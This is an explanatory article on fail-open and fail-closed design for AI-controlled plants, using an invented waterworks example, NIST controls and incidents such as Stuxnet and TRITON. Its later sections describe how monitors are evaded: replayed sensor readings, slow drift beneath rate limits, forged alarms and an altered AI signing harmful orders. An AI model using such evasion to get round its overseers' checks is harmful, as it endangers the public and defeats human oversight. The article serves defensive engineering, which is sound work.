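# Fail-open and fail-closed design for AI-controlled systems, and manual override by an independent channel

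## What failing open and failing closed mean

Fail-open and fail-closed design means deciding in advance what happens to an activity when the thing that controls or checks it stops working. Engineers face this choice with locks, valves, firewalls and train brakes, and also with equipment run by an artificial intelligence (AI).

An electric door lock is a simple example. A lock that needs power to hold the door shut fails open. If the power goes out, people can escape a fire, but a thief can also walk in. A lock that needs power to release the door fails closed, which keeps the thief out but may trap the people inside. Manufacturers sell both kinds, and an installer can switch some models from one to the other by moving two screws. The right setting depends on what is behind the door and who might need to get through it.

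A system **fails open** when a check or controller fails and the activity it governs continues without it. It **fails closed** when the failure blocks the activity until someone restores trust in the check or controller. For the lock, the activity is walking through the door.

A door can often keep thieves out during a power cut and still let people escape a fire. Many locks that stay locked when the power fails have a mechanical handle on the inside. Such a door fails closed for people entering and open for people leaving, because its designer chose a failure mode for each separately.

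"Open" means different things in different trades. A valve that fails open lets the flow through, but an electrical circuit that fails open has a gap that stops the current. A plant engineer told that the cooling "failed open" may picture water running, while an electrician pictures a dead pump. Many burglar and fire alarms run a constant current around a closed loop, so a cut wire opens the circuit and sets off the alarm. For checks and controllers, "open" has the same meaning as it does for valves. Naming the activity as well as the direction, as in "dosing continues" or "traffic stops", is the safest way to avoid confusion.

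### Safe, secure, operational, silent

"Open" and "closed" describe what the activity does after a failure. Engineers use other words to describe whether that behavior is good.

A *fail-safe* system does little or no harm when it fails. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a split pipe or an uncoupled carriage releases the pressure and the brakes come on.

A *fail-secure* system keeps out unauthorized people and data even when it fails. A firewall, which filters traffic between a private network and the outside world, is fail-secure if it blocks all traffic when it crashes.

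A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. Some aircraft carry three identical navigation units and compare their outputs. When one unit disagrees with the other two, the system continues with the two that agree. If those two later disagree, the comparison reveals a fault but not which unit has it, so the system disconnects itself.

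A *fail-silent* component gives correct output or none at all. For example, two processors can run the same calculation while a circuit cuts off the output as soon as their results differ. Downstream components then only have to handle missing output, which is much easier than handling wrong output.

These properties can conflict. In a fire, the fail-safe door unlocks while the fail-secure door stays locked. Neither property always corresponds to failing open or to failing closed. The train is safe because it stops, but an aircraft in mid-air can't stop, so it has to be fail-operational. A designer wants a *safe state*, a condition the system can reach and hold in which the harm at issue is acceptably unlikely. The system doesn't have to be at a standstill. For example, traffic lights have a monitor that detects conflicting signals, such as green in every direction. It then switches the whole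 junction to flashing lights, and cars keep crossing with more caution.

### The default in computer security

In an early computer security paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They thought that granting access unless the system finds a reason to refuse was the wrong starting point for a secure design.

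They gave two arguments for denying access by default. First, the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the things they are protecting, and a default of "no" does less damage in those cases. Second, bugs are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission. Such a bug tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, so someone fixes it. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should have stayed out, and in normal use nobody may ever notice.

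"Fail-safe" can describe a door that opens when it fails or a default that refuses access. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default is a good one, but they were writing about stored information, where a user who can't open a file can call an administrator and wait. Even there, they didn't consider refusal harmless. They counted denying an authorized user the use of a system as one of three kinds of security violation, along with unauthorized reading and unauthorized changing of information. They also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If the refused request is an order to a water pump, people will also notice the refusal quickly, but perhaps because they have lost their water supply.

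### What the NIST controls require

The same division appears throughout the main US government catalogue of computer safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue lists numbered "controls" that an organization can adopt. Many relate to failure, and five matter most here.

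SC-24, "fail in known state", requires a system to fail to a state the organization has chosen beforehand, while preserving chosen information about what the system was doing. NIST explains that failing to a known state keeps information confidential, intact and available. A known safe state also helps prevent failures that injure people or destroy property, and the preserved information makes it easier to restart the system.

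SC-7(18), "fail secure", covers the devices at a network's boundary, such as routers and firewalls. If one of them breaks, the failure must not let outside information in or release inside information without authorization.

Under NIST's CP-12, "safe mode", a system restricts its operations when it detects conditions that the organization has listed. It might run only the few functions that can work with limited power or a slow connection. The switch to safe mode can be automatic or manual, and NIST intends it for settings such as nuclear power plants, civilian space operations and air traffic control.

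SI-17, "fail-safe procedures", pairs each listed failure, such as a loss of communication between critical components, with a procedure. The procedures include alerting the operators and telling them specifically what to do next, which may be to do nothing, shut down a process, restart the system, restore its settings or call somebody.

SC-37 concerns out-of-band channels, which are separate from the paths that carry normal traffic. An override command needs such a channel when the normal path is suspect. Channels that seem separate may still share equipment. In its guidance on backup telephone and data lines, NIST warns that two providers may use the same physical cable.

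This wording is current. NIST published the fifth revision of the catalogue in 2020, and minor release 5.2.0, issued in August 2025, changed none of the five. NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), updated in July 2026, lists no later release.

Four of these five deal with a system's own response to failure, and of those four only "fail secure" specifies a direction, which is closed. This fits the neighbouring control SC-7(5), which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's default to networks by blocking all traffic except what someone has specifically approved. The other three leave the direction for the organization to choose. The text of SC-24 has bracketed gaps where the organization writes in the state, the failures, the components and the information to preserve. An auditor can check that a plant has filled in these gaps, but no general catalogue could establish whether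 the chosen state is safe, because that depends on the plant.

The catalogue also includes an option between failing open and failing closed. Under CP-13, an organization keeps a substitute security mechanism for when the main one is unavailable or compromised. NIST's example is giving senior staff one-time pads, lists of single-use codes, if an attacker has compromised their usual login tokens. The substitute may be weaker, but it lets work continue with a security check still in place. In the 2025 release, NIST applied a similar idea to whole systems by adding a control called SA-24. NIST describes it as meaning that designers should plan for a system to withstand an attack and keep its critical functions running.

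None of these controls is specific to AI. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on "overlays", which adapt the catalogue for AI systems, and in early 2026 it was collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI.

### An AI at a water works

An invented example shows where these choices arise. A waterworks draws water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine to kill germs and pumps it up to a hilltop tank, from which it flows down to a town of 50,000 people. An AI sets the pumps and the chlorine dose. By day the pumps move 500 cubic metres an hour, and the AI aims for 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. The acceptable range is 0.5 to 2.

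In each round of control, *sensors* measure the flow, the tank level and the chlorine in the treated water. The *network* carries their readings to the *AI controller*, a program that works out new pump speeds and a new chlorine feed. Its orders go to a *guard*, a separate and much simpler program that checks each order against fixed limits and blocks any that would put more than 2 milligrams of chlorine in a litre. The guard sends the remaining orders to the *actuators*, the devices that carry them out: the pump motors, the valves and the small dosing pump that injects the chlorine. An *operator* watches the readings on a screen and can take over by hand.

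Any of these parts can fail, and one may fail open while another fails closed. Suppose the part of the guard that checks chlorine orders crashes. If it fails open, the AI's chlorine orders reach the dosing pump unchecked. If it fails closed, no new chlorine order gets through.

Failing closed can still lead to too much chlorine, because the dosing pump will keep following its last order unless someone has designed it otherwise. The concentration of chlorine is the feed divided by the flow, ignoring the chlorine that reacts away in the water. At noon the feed is 500 grams an hour into 500 cubic metres an hour, which makes 1 gram per cubic metre, or 1 milligram per litre. At night the AI, whose orders to the water pumps still go through, slows the flow to 200 cubic metres an hour. The feed has not changed, so the concentration rises to 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5 milligrams per litre, which is over the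 limit.

A crash at night has the opposite effect. The feed sticks at 200 grams an hour, and when the pumps speed up to 800 cubic metres an hour for the morning rush, the concentration drops to 0.25 grams per cubic metre, half the minimum. In both cases the guard failed closed and the dosing failed open. A specification that covered only the guard would leave out the dosing failure.

### Plausible but false output

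The failures described so far are easy to spot. A part that stops working entirely is the easiest, because the rest of the system can detect that its readings are no longer arriving and start the response the designers chose.

A part can also fail by giving a value that is detectably wrong. Engineers often design sensors so that real readings use only the middle of the signal range. A broken wire then produces a value at the very bottom or top, which the system can recognize as a fault and treat much as it treats a missing signal.

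The hard case is a part that gives plausible but false output. Suppose the chlorine sensor gets dirty and sticks at 1.6 milligrams per litre. That is above the AI's target, so the AI cuts the feed, and it keeps cutting because the reading doesn't change. The guard has only an upper limit, so it passes every order. The operator sees 1.6 on the screen, a little high but within bounds, while the chlorine in the water falls towards zero. Every part except the sensor is working as designed. An attacker could get the same result by falsifying the sensor's readings or by altering the AI to order a little less chlorine each hour.

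Fail open and fail closed both describe what happens when a part fails, and both need something to signal the failure. Nothing does so here, so even a well-designed fail-closed rule at the works would never trigger. A fail-silent design would replace the false reading with no reading, but only if there is something to compare the reading with. Two sensors of the same make in the same dirty water may well stick at the same time.

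An AI controller makes the difficulty worse in one respect. An engineer can check a simple controller's order by working out what it should have been. But the works bought the AI because it finds settings that simple rules miss, so an unusual order might be a fault or one of those settings.

NIST's control SI-22, "information diversity", addresses part of this problem. Under it, an organization names alternative sources of information for its essential functions and uses them when the main source is corrupted or unavailable, even if they are less precise. At the water works, staff could weigh the chlorine store. If it loses 100 grams in an hour while 500 cubic metres of water go through, the dose is 0.2 milligrams per litre, whatever the sensor reads. But somebody has to compare that figure with the sensor's reading before staff know that they should switch sources.

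Suppose the waterworks learns that it cannot trust the AI's dosing. It has no obviously safe option. If the AI carries on, the dose may drift in either direction: too much chlorine harms the people who drink the water, and too little lets germs through. If the works switches off the dosing but leaves the pumps running, it sends untreated water to the town. Switching off the pumps as well is better for a while, because a full hilltop tank holds 3,000 cubic metres, which is six hours' supply at the daytime rate. After that the taps and fire hydrants run dry, and as the pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep into the mains through leaks. Which option is least bad depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how many of those six hours are left.

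## Deciding what each function should do when it cannot be trusted

The AI at the waterworks sets the chlorine dose, runs the pumps and picks the hours when electricity is cheapest. Losing the cheap hours would only raise the electricity bill, but if the AI stops the pumps, the town has six hours of water left. Because the consequences differ, designers do better to choose a response for each function before anything fails than to set one rule for the whole AI.

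The procedure has five steps:

1. List the functions, including the ones that look harmless.
2. For each function, write down the harm of wrongly continuing and the harm of wrongly halting.
3. Note the time to harm, which is the time between a dangerous fault and the damage it causes if nobody intervenes.
4. Choose a response.
5. Record who may change that response.

### Writing down both harms

Aircraft engineers do something similar. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a "functional hazard assessment", in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems was lost or malfunctioned. They grade each effect on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". They also consider functions together, because two failures that are minor separately can be catastrophic in combination.

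A command can cause harm through its timing as well as by being absent or wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019), a set of slides on a hazard analysis method, gives prompts for finding these hazards. An engineer asks whether a hazard arises if the controller doesn't give the command, if it does, if it gives the command too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops giving it too soon.

If the AI doesn't order chlorine to be injected, germs get through. If it gives the order while the water pumps are off, chlorine builds up in the still pipe and goes out as a concentrated slug when the pumps restart. If the order comes late, after the pumps have sped up for the morning, some water leaves with too little chlorine. If the dosing stops before the pumps do, the last of the water gets none. The waterworks therefore has to decide what the pumps and the dosing should do together.

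A short calculation often gives the time to harm. If dosing stops while the pumps keep running, 500 cubic metres of unchlorinated water enter the hilltop tank each hour, which holds 3,000, and 500 leave it. If the water mixes fully, a fraction e^(−t/6) of the chlorine is left after t hours. The level falls from 1 milligram per litre to the minimum of 0.5 in 6 × ln 2 hours, or about 4.2. An overdose can cause harm sooner. If water at 5 milligrams per litre gets past the guard, the tank passes the upper limit of 2 in about 1.7 hours. Real tanks mix unevenly, so a careful designer would allow less time.

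For four of the functions at the works, the finished list might look like this:

| Function | Harm of wrongly continuing | Harm of wrongly halting | Time to harm | Response | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the chlorine dose | Germs or excess chlorine reach the town | Untreated water reaches the town | 1.7 hours | Continue with limits, then use the fallback controller | Plant manager and chemist together |
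| Running the pumps | Tank overflows or runs low | Taps and hydrants run dry | 6 hours | Fallback: a float switch in the tank | Plant manager |
| Picking cheap hours | Larger electricity bill | Larger electricity bill | Weeks | Halt, and pump to a fixed timetable | Shift operator |
| Supplier's remote login | An intruder alters the AI | Repairs take longer | Minutes | Halt | Security officer |

The last column is there because people on shift during an incident are under pressure to switch off whatever is in their way. The column also concerns the supplier. In joint guidance on AI in industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advise owners to specify when certain AI features can be switched on or off, and to keep that control with the operator. A paper copy of the list is also useful, since an incident may disable the computers that hold the file.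 For the same reason, *UR E26* (2023), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical rules for ships, requires a paper copy of a ship's incident response plan.

### The responses, from continuing to halting

The mildest response is to let the function continue. This suits functions where a wrong output does little damage, or where the failed part was only an extra check. Many commercial products work this way. According to *Setup Behavior Upon Failure*, Check Point's web firewall fails open by default under load or errors, so that traffic keeps flowing.

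A designer can also let the AI continue within limits. At the works, the AI might keep control of the chlorine, but only between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. The guard would calculate the dose from the feed and the flow rather than from the chlorine sensor. The lower limit would have stopped the AI from cutting the chlorine towards zero when the sensor stuck.

Another option is to hold the last value. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a version it calls "fail stale", in which the system keeps running on the last configuration that worked if a new one is unusable. For physical equipment, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) includes holding the last known *good* value among the settings that industrial components should offer. The ship equipment rules in IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023) list the "last-known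 value" without specifying that it be good, so after an attack the held value may be the attacker's. Even a good value can become outdated, as the works' chlorine feed setting did when the flow dropped at night.

The works can avoid that problem by handing the dosing to a fallback controller, such as a very simple program that adds 1 gram of chlorine for every cubic metre pumped. It wastes some chlorine because it can't adjust to cleaner river water as the AI does, but an engineer can check it in an afternoon. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this kind of fallback, to traditional automation or manual control, for any process that AI runs, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch.

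The last response is to halt. Cutting the power does not always do this, because a valve with a spring may open when it loses power. ISA therefore treats "unpowered" as one possible state for an output, alongside a held value and a fixed value that the owner sets. It also allows a "dynamic" setting, in which the component selects among these according to the current situation. Ships need this flexibility because, as IACS notes, the right fallback may differ between entering port and crossing the open sea.

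### When halting is worth its cost

Suppose the works has some reason to doubt the AI's dosing. Let p be the probability that the AI has lost its integrity, judged from the alarms and how often such alarms are false. Let C be the harm from letting the AI continue if it has lost its integrity. Let H be the harm from halting, which occurs whether or not anything was wrong.

Continuing does no harm if the AI is fine and costs C if it isn't, so its expected cost is pC. Halting costs H. The works should halt when

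pC > H, or equivalently p > H/C.

Suppose C, the cost of illness, medical care and flushing the mains, is $1,000,000. H, the cost of halting the dosing and the pumps for eight hours while staff check the AI, is $100,000, given that the tank can cover only six of those hours. The works should then halt when p is above H/C, or 10%.

That changes if the works can also continue with limits. Say that the limited mode costs D, for hand testing and extra chlorine, and leaves a fraction r of the harm. Its expected cost is D + prC. With D = $10,000 and r = 0.1, the three responses compare like this:

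| Probability that integrity is lost | Continue | Continue with limits | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **$5,000** | $10,500 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | **$15,000** | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | **$60,000** | $100,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $105,000 | **$100,000** |

The switching points are the values of p at which two options have the same expected cost. Limiting beats continuing when D + prC < pC, which gives p > D/((1 − r)C) = 10,000/900,000, or about 1.1%. Halting beats limiting when H < D + prC, which gives p > (H − D)/(rC) = 90,000/100,000, or 90%. So the works should continue when p is below about 1.1%, limit the AI between 1.1% and 90%, and halt only above 90%.

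The limited mode is the best choice over most of the range because it is cheap and removes most of the harm. The upper figure depends heavily on r, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the limits leave half the harm instead of a tenth, the works should limit the AI only between 2% and 18%. In general, a limited mode is worth having only if D is less than (1 − r)H.

The same method applies to any response on the list. Each has a fixed cost and leaves some fraction of the harm, and the works picks the one with the lowest total cost at the current p. Suppose the fallback controller costs $30,000 to run until the AI is back and leaves 2% of the harm. It costs less than the limited mode once p passes 25%, and less than halting at every p, since its total is only $50,000 even when p is 100%. A works with a good fallback controller may never need to stop the water because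 its AI can't be trusted.

### Functions that should never simply halt

The cost of halting varies widely, and the 10% threshold changes with it. If staff could check and restart the AI in three hours, the tank would cover the whole gap and H might be $5,000, mostly for overtime. The limited mode would then cost more than it was worth, and the works should halt as soon as p passed 0.5%.

Suppose instead that the halt would last all day and H was $200,000. Halting would then never be the best choice if the original limited mode was available, because that mode would cost only $10,000 + $100,000 = $110,000 even if the works were certain that the AI had lost its integrity.

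The extreme case is a hospital ventilator whose AI adjusts the breaths of a patient who can't breathe unaided. Bad settings may injure or kill the patient, but stopping the machine almost certainly will kill them. If C is $1,000,000 and H is $5,000,000, the rule justifies halting only when p is above 500%, which is impossible. Other dollar values give the same result as long as halting is worse than continuing with a faulty controller. The ventilator should instead sound an alarm and switch to a fixed breathing pattern, and a nurse should be ready to squeeze air in by hand.

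### Harms without a price

The cost rule needs a price for every harm, but some harms can't be sensibly priced. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by limiting the probability of such harms. Under the FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure condition must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it, however much money a weaker design would save. A waterworks could similarly rule out any response that leaves too high a chance of mass poisoning, then use the cost rule to choose among the rest.

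The FAA also wants engineers to handle uncertain failure rates conservatively, which is difficult here. Overestimating C makes the works halt more often, while overestimating H makes it halt less often. When both mistakes can hurt people, neither is clearly the cautious choice. The works loses revenue when it halts, but the town bears most of the harm if the water is bad, so an owner who counts only the company's money will get the wrong answer.

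The rule also wrongly treats the decision as final, when a halt is often easy to reverse and a poisoning isn't. Suppose p is 5% and a three-hour halt, costing $5,000, is long enough to test whether the AI has lost its integrity, though not to repair it. The works restarts if the AI is fine and otherwise stays down for the full eight hours, at a cost of $100,000. The expected cost is 0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $9,750, against $15,000 for running with limits. So a short halt for testing can be worthwhile even when p is too low to justify a long one.

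### Stops that do not prevent the harm

The calculation also assumed that halting removes all the harm. But if the AI has been overdosing for two hours, the bad water is already in the tank, and the town can still drink it after the pumps stop. If halting leaves half the harm, its expected loss is H + 0.5pC. That is higher than the expected loss of the limited mode at every p, so the works should never halt on those numbers. Warning the town and flushing the tank would be better.

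*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI systems, reports that in four of five documented AI harms nothing stopped the system. It recommends planning for some stops to fail. A designer who relies on a halt should therefore account for the chance that it fails when estimating the remaining harm.

### Many units halting at once

The waterworks' figure for H applies when only one works stops and neighbouring towns can send water by truck. If one company's AI runs forty works and a bad update raises the same alarm at all of them, no neighbours are left to help, and the fortieth halt does far more harm than the first.

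Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city, built to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally to ask for confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that a spike in confirmation requests delayed the responses. Some taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

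One car that pauses for advice is a small nuisance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency responders after an earthquake or during a fire. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

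Software can spread the cause of a halt just as quickly. Configuration changes at Cloudflare used to reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds, and twice, in November and December 2025, a wrong configuration took down the network in seconds. Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually and checks for trouble along the way. A designer of a fleet therefore needs to estimate H for the number of units that one cause could stop, and look for ways to reduce that number.

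### An attacker who knows the response

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can exploit the way the works responds to an alarm. If the works always halts when a certain alarm sounds, someone who can fake that alarm can shut off the town's water without tampering with the AI. Ten false alarms would cost $1,000,000, as much as one successful poisoning. They would cost $100,000 if the alarm only put the AI into its limited mode.

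An attacker can exploit a firewall that fails open, letting traffic through when it is overloaded, by overloading it and then sending in whatever it would have blocked. If the firewall fails closed and blocks everything instead, the overload takes the website down. The designer has to consider which of these outcomes the attacker would prefer.

IACS's equipment rules sensibly require a ship's systems to maintain essential functions while an attacker floods them with traffic. The systems may run in a degraded mode but may not fail in a way that could create a hazard. The shipbuilder's integrator must demonstrate a safe response to such an attack before the ship enters service. Staff at the works could likewise test each response by asking what an outsider could gain by deliberately triggering it ten times in a row.

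### The argument for always failing closed

Given these difficulties, some engineers prefer a fixed default. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes one version, drawing on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Each hazardous operation needs a permit tied to a protective barrier. The sensors, wiring and logic that make up the protection can also fail. If the protection can't remain effective, the system withdraws the permit, so the default for critical functions is "operation not permitted".

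*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a similarly strict rule for AI models. If a model has run with more autonomy than its safeguards could handle and losses have followed, it must halt. It may not resume until someone has audited what it did, repaired the harm and validated the safeguards against what the model has shown it can do.

A fixed default needs no estimate of p, which is useful because nobody may have a good one during an attack. It also protects functions that the designers forgot to list, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for refusing access by default. Perhaps the best argument for it is that owners who decide case by case will tend to exaggerate the harm of stopping, because every false stop brings complaints and expense, while the harm of wrongly continuing stays hypothetical until it happens. Exceptions will then accumulate over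 the years.

The main objection to a fixed default is that it only works if the stopped condition is safe. Stopping an accelerator loses physicists some data, but stopping a town's water supply leaves people without drinking water or fire hydrants. IACS forbids security measures on ships that cause a loss of safety, control or monitoring functions with consequences for health, safety or the environment. It also wants ships' response plans to give priority to options that need neither a shutdown nor a transfer to local control. Its general requirement still describes the fallback as a "stable, stopped condition", although the details beneath it also accept other safe states and a handover to another system or a person.

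After its two outages, Cloudflare reviewed how each important product could fail and decided case by case how it should respond. Its teams chose the last good configuration where possible, and otherwise chose to fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service was better than none. The November outage began with a failed update to a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. If the classifier now receives data it can't read, it keeps its old configuration, and if that is missing, it fails open. This seems right for a bot filter, since a few hours of unwanted bots do less harm than taking customers' websites offline. But a readable file with wrong contents would still get through, because the fallback only applies to data that the system recognizes as bad.

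Any list of functions will have gaps, as supporters of a fixed default can point out, but either default, open or closed, can cause harm when applied to a function the list omits. For example, failing closed would turn off an omitted function that keeps the hydrants under pressure.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because halting an AI doesn't have to halt the service. If the waterworks has a fallback controller that can run the dosing and the pumps, it can cut off the AI at the first serious doubt with little disruption to the town. *The Law of Stop* argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to sustain essential services during an AI interruption. It finds that existing rules on emergency operations and recovery don't require them to be able to deliver those services without AI. Such a duty would cost money, but it would make failing closed practical in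 many more places.

Access and physical processes still need different defaults. On ships, IACS requires systems to refuse connections from untrusted networks unless authorized people on board approve them, while the essential machinery keeps working. ISA says login checks should not hinder fast emergency actions on the spot. A waterworks could likewise refuse any remote login or new AI permission that nobody has approved. It could also require a completed row in the list before the AI is allowed to control pumps, valves or dosing equipment.

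## Detecting lost integrity without constant false stops

The waterworks decides whether to continue, limit the AI or halt based on the probability that the AI has lost its integrity. Staff have to infer that probability from automatic checks, each of which catches some failures and misses others.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. A *watchdog timer* is a separate countdown that restarts with each heartbeat. If the AI controller sends a heartbeat every second and the countdown lasts five seconds, a crash or a cut cable triggers the fallback within five seconds.

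A watchdog detects only a missing heartbeat, so an AI that orders a dangerous dose every second will pass. Even a frozen AI can pass if a separate part of the program sends the heartbeat. A better design sends the heartbeat only after the program has read the sensors, calculated a dose and issued the order.

The guard needs a watchdog at least as much as the AI does. If the guard fails in a way that lets every order through, nothing at the works changes, because the AI's orders are normally fine. Staff might find out months later, when the AI orders an overdose. To prevent this, the dosing pump can accept the AI's orders only while the guard keeps sending a pulse. If the pulse stops, dosing switches to the fallback controller. A guard can keep pulsing while its limit check is broken, so staff should also test the check occasionally. They can run the dosing on the fallback controller, send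 the guard a test order for 3 milligrams per litre, and confirm that it blocks the order.

### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects values outside fixed limits, and a rate check rejects values that change too fast. Both are good at catching crude errors. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a reported 2025 attack on a Norwegian dam in which the intruders tried to enter a setting of 999%.

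*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a fuller set of limits for an AI agent that adjusts a real industrial air-drying plant. Every command passes through one program, which checks that the agent may change that setting, that the value is in range and that no person has changed the plant's settings recently. The program also limits the size of each step and the total change, both per hour and overall, and makes the agent wait between changes. After writing a value, the program reads it back and records the command.

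The limit on total change matters because an altered AI could cut the chlorine dose slowly enough to pass every rate check. At 0.02 milligrams per litre each hour, the dose would fall from 1 milligram per litre to the minimum of 0.5 in 25 hours. If the AI needed a person's approval to change the dose by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre in total, the decline would stop after 10 hours.

Fixed limits cause few false stops, but they miss many altered readings. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added artificial attacks at four levels of severity to recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but for the median attack it flagged none of the altered readings at the three milder levels and only 11% at the most severe.

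Too little change can also be a warning. A working sensor always shows some noise, so half an hour of identical readings would have exposed the chlorine sensor that stuck at 1.6. Blakely found that a detector based only on how fast readings change rated frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones. It also missed attacks that shifted every reading by the same amount. Detectors that compared each reading with its normal value caught the frozen sensors, so a works needs both kinds of detector.

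### Checking one reading against another

Physical laws connect many of a plant's readings. The volume of water in the hilltop tank must change by the inflow minus the outflow:

ΔV = (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt.

If the pumps deliver 500 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 450, the tank should gain 50 an hour. If the level sensor shows a loss of 100 instead, either a reading is false or water is escaping. An attacker who falsifies the level also has to falsify the flows to match.

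In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) used software to extract rules like this from records of normal operation at SWaT, a small water treatment plant used for security research. Five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine rules detected 20. The rules can cover only what the plant measures. Switching a pump on or off can also briefly break a rule when nothing is wrong.

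The works can also vote among several measurements of the same quantity, as some aircraft do with their three navigation units. Suppose it has three chlorine sensors, each of which independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a bad dose 5% of the time. If the works acts only when at least two give an alarm, false alarms fall to 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%, and misses fall to 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³, or about 0.7%. With only two sensors, the works can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Acting only when both give an alarm raises misses to almost 10%, while acting when either does raises false alarms to about 2%.

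Voting helps much less if identical sensors get dirty and stick at the same time. The works could instead use readings from an electrode and from an instrument that adds a dye and measures the color, along with a dose calculated from the weight of the chlorine store. Even this mixture fails if an attacker controls a network that carries all three readings.

### Signed commands and attestation

A digital signature lets a device verify who sent a command and that nobody altered it in transit. The signed message should include a counter or the time, because otherwise an attacker can record a valid command and resend it later. Much industrial equipment lacks this protection. Mattos and colleagues point out that Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, has neither encryption nor authentication.

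A signature doesn't show that an order is sensible. An AI that an attacker has altered will sign harmful orders with its genuine key, and attackers can also steal keys.

*Attestation* lets a device prove which software it is running. Typically, a protected chip calculates and signs a short fingerprint of the software, which changes if any part of the software does. Another computer compares this fingerprint with the approved version's. At the works, the fingerprint should cover the AI's model file and the guard's limits as well as the program code. Attestation detects altered files, but not changes made in memory after the chip calculates the fingerprint, or flaws already in the approved version, such as those of an AI trained on corrupted data. It also does not detect false sensor readings, which can mislead an unaltered AI.

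A related check exposed an attack on a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017. The attackers used malware called TRITON to reprogram the safety controllers, which shut down the plant when it becomes dangerous. An analysis by samvartaka (2018) noted that the protocol for programming these controllers lacked authentication. However, the controllers compared the code on their redundant processors. When the comparison failed, they shut down the plant safely, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The resulting investigation uncovered the malware (*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, 2022).

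### Stuxnet and replayed readings

The best-known case of plausible but false readings is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found two separate attacks in the malware's code, both meant to damage the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich the uranium.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that the gas couldn't escape. Meanwhile, it played a 21-second loop of recorded sensor values to the control program, the software alarms and the operators' screens. Separate pressure controllers should have opened exhaust valves, but the malware probably changed the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure looked normal.

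Langner found that Stuxnet did not replay readings when it changed the centrifuges' speed, contrary to many accounts. This later attack suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the speeds from before the attack. A screen that drew on this memory would have shown the usual 63,000 revolutions per minute while the malware was slowing the centrifuges towards 120. Staff could have heard the difference if they had taken off their ear protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI's output with their own senses and with alternative sensors. At the works, for example, an operator could test a glass of tap water by hand.

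Replay defeats most statistical detectors because the readings are genuine but old. Blakely tested 11 detectors on the sodium loop and on a simulated chemical plant, with thresholds set so that each flagged at most 0.1% of normal readings. At the second severity level, the best traditional statistical methods flagged essentially all the altered readings in seven of nine attacks on the sodium loop. Every family of detectors scored 0.00 against replay on both plants.

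The neural networks also did much worse on the real loop than on the simulator. They flagged at most 12% of any attack's altered readings on the real loop, but reached 100% for one attack on the simulator. Plant operators should therefore be wary of a vendor's simulated results. Real attacks may also be harder to detect than these artificial ones, which didn't adapt to the detectors. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which attackers fooled detectors that had performed well on clean data.

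*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes "physical watermarking", a defense against replay in which the controller adds small, secret, random changes to its commands and checks that the readings respond. The works could move the chlorine dose up or down by 0.03 milligrams per litre at random times, and replayed readings wouldn't follow these changes. The changes make control slightly worse, even when nobody is attacking. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) mentions two options that disturb control less: adding the watermark only periodically, or putting timestamps on the data.

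### Attackers who know the plant

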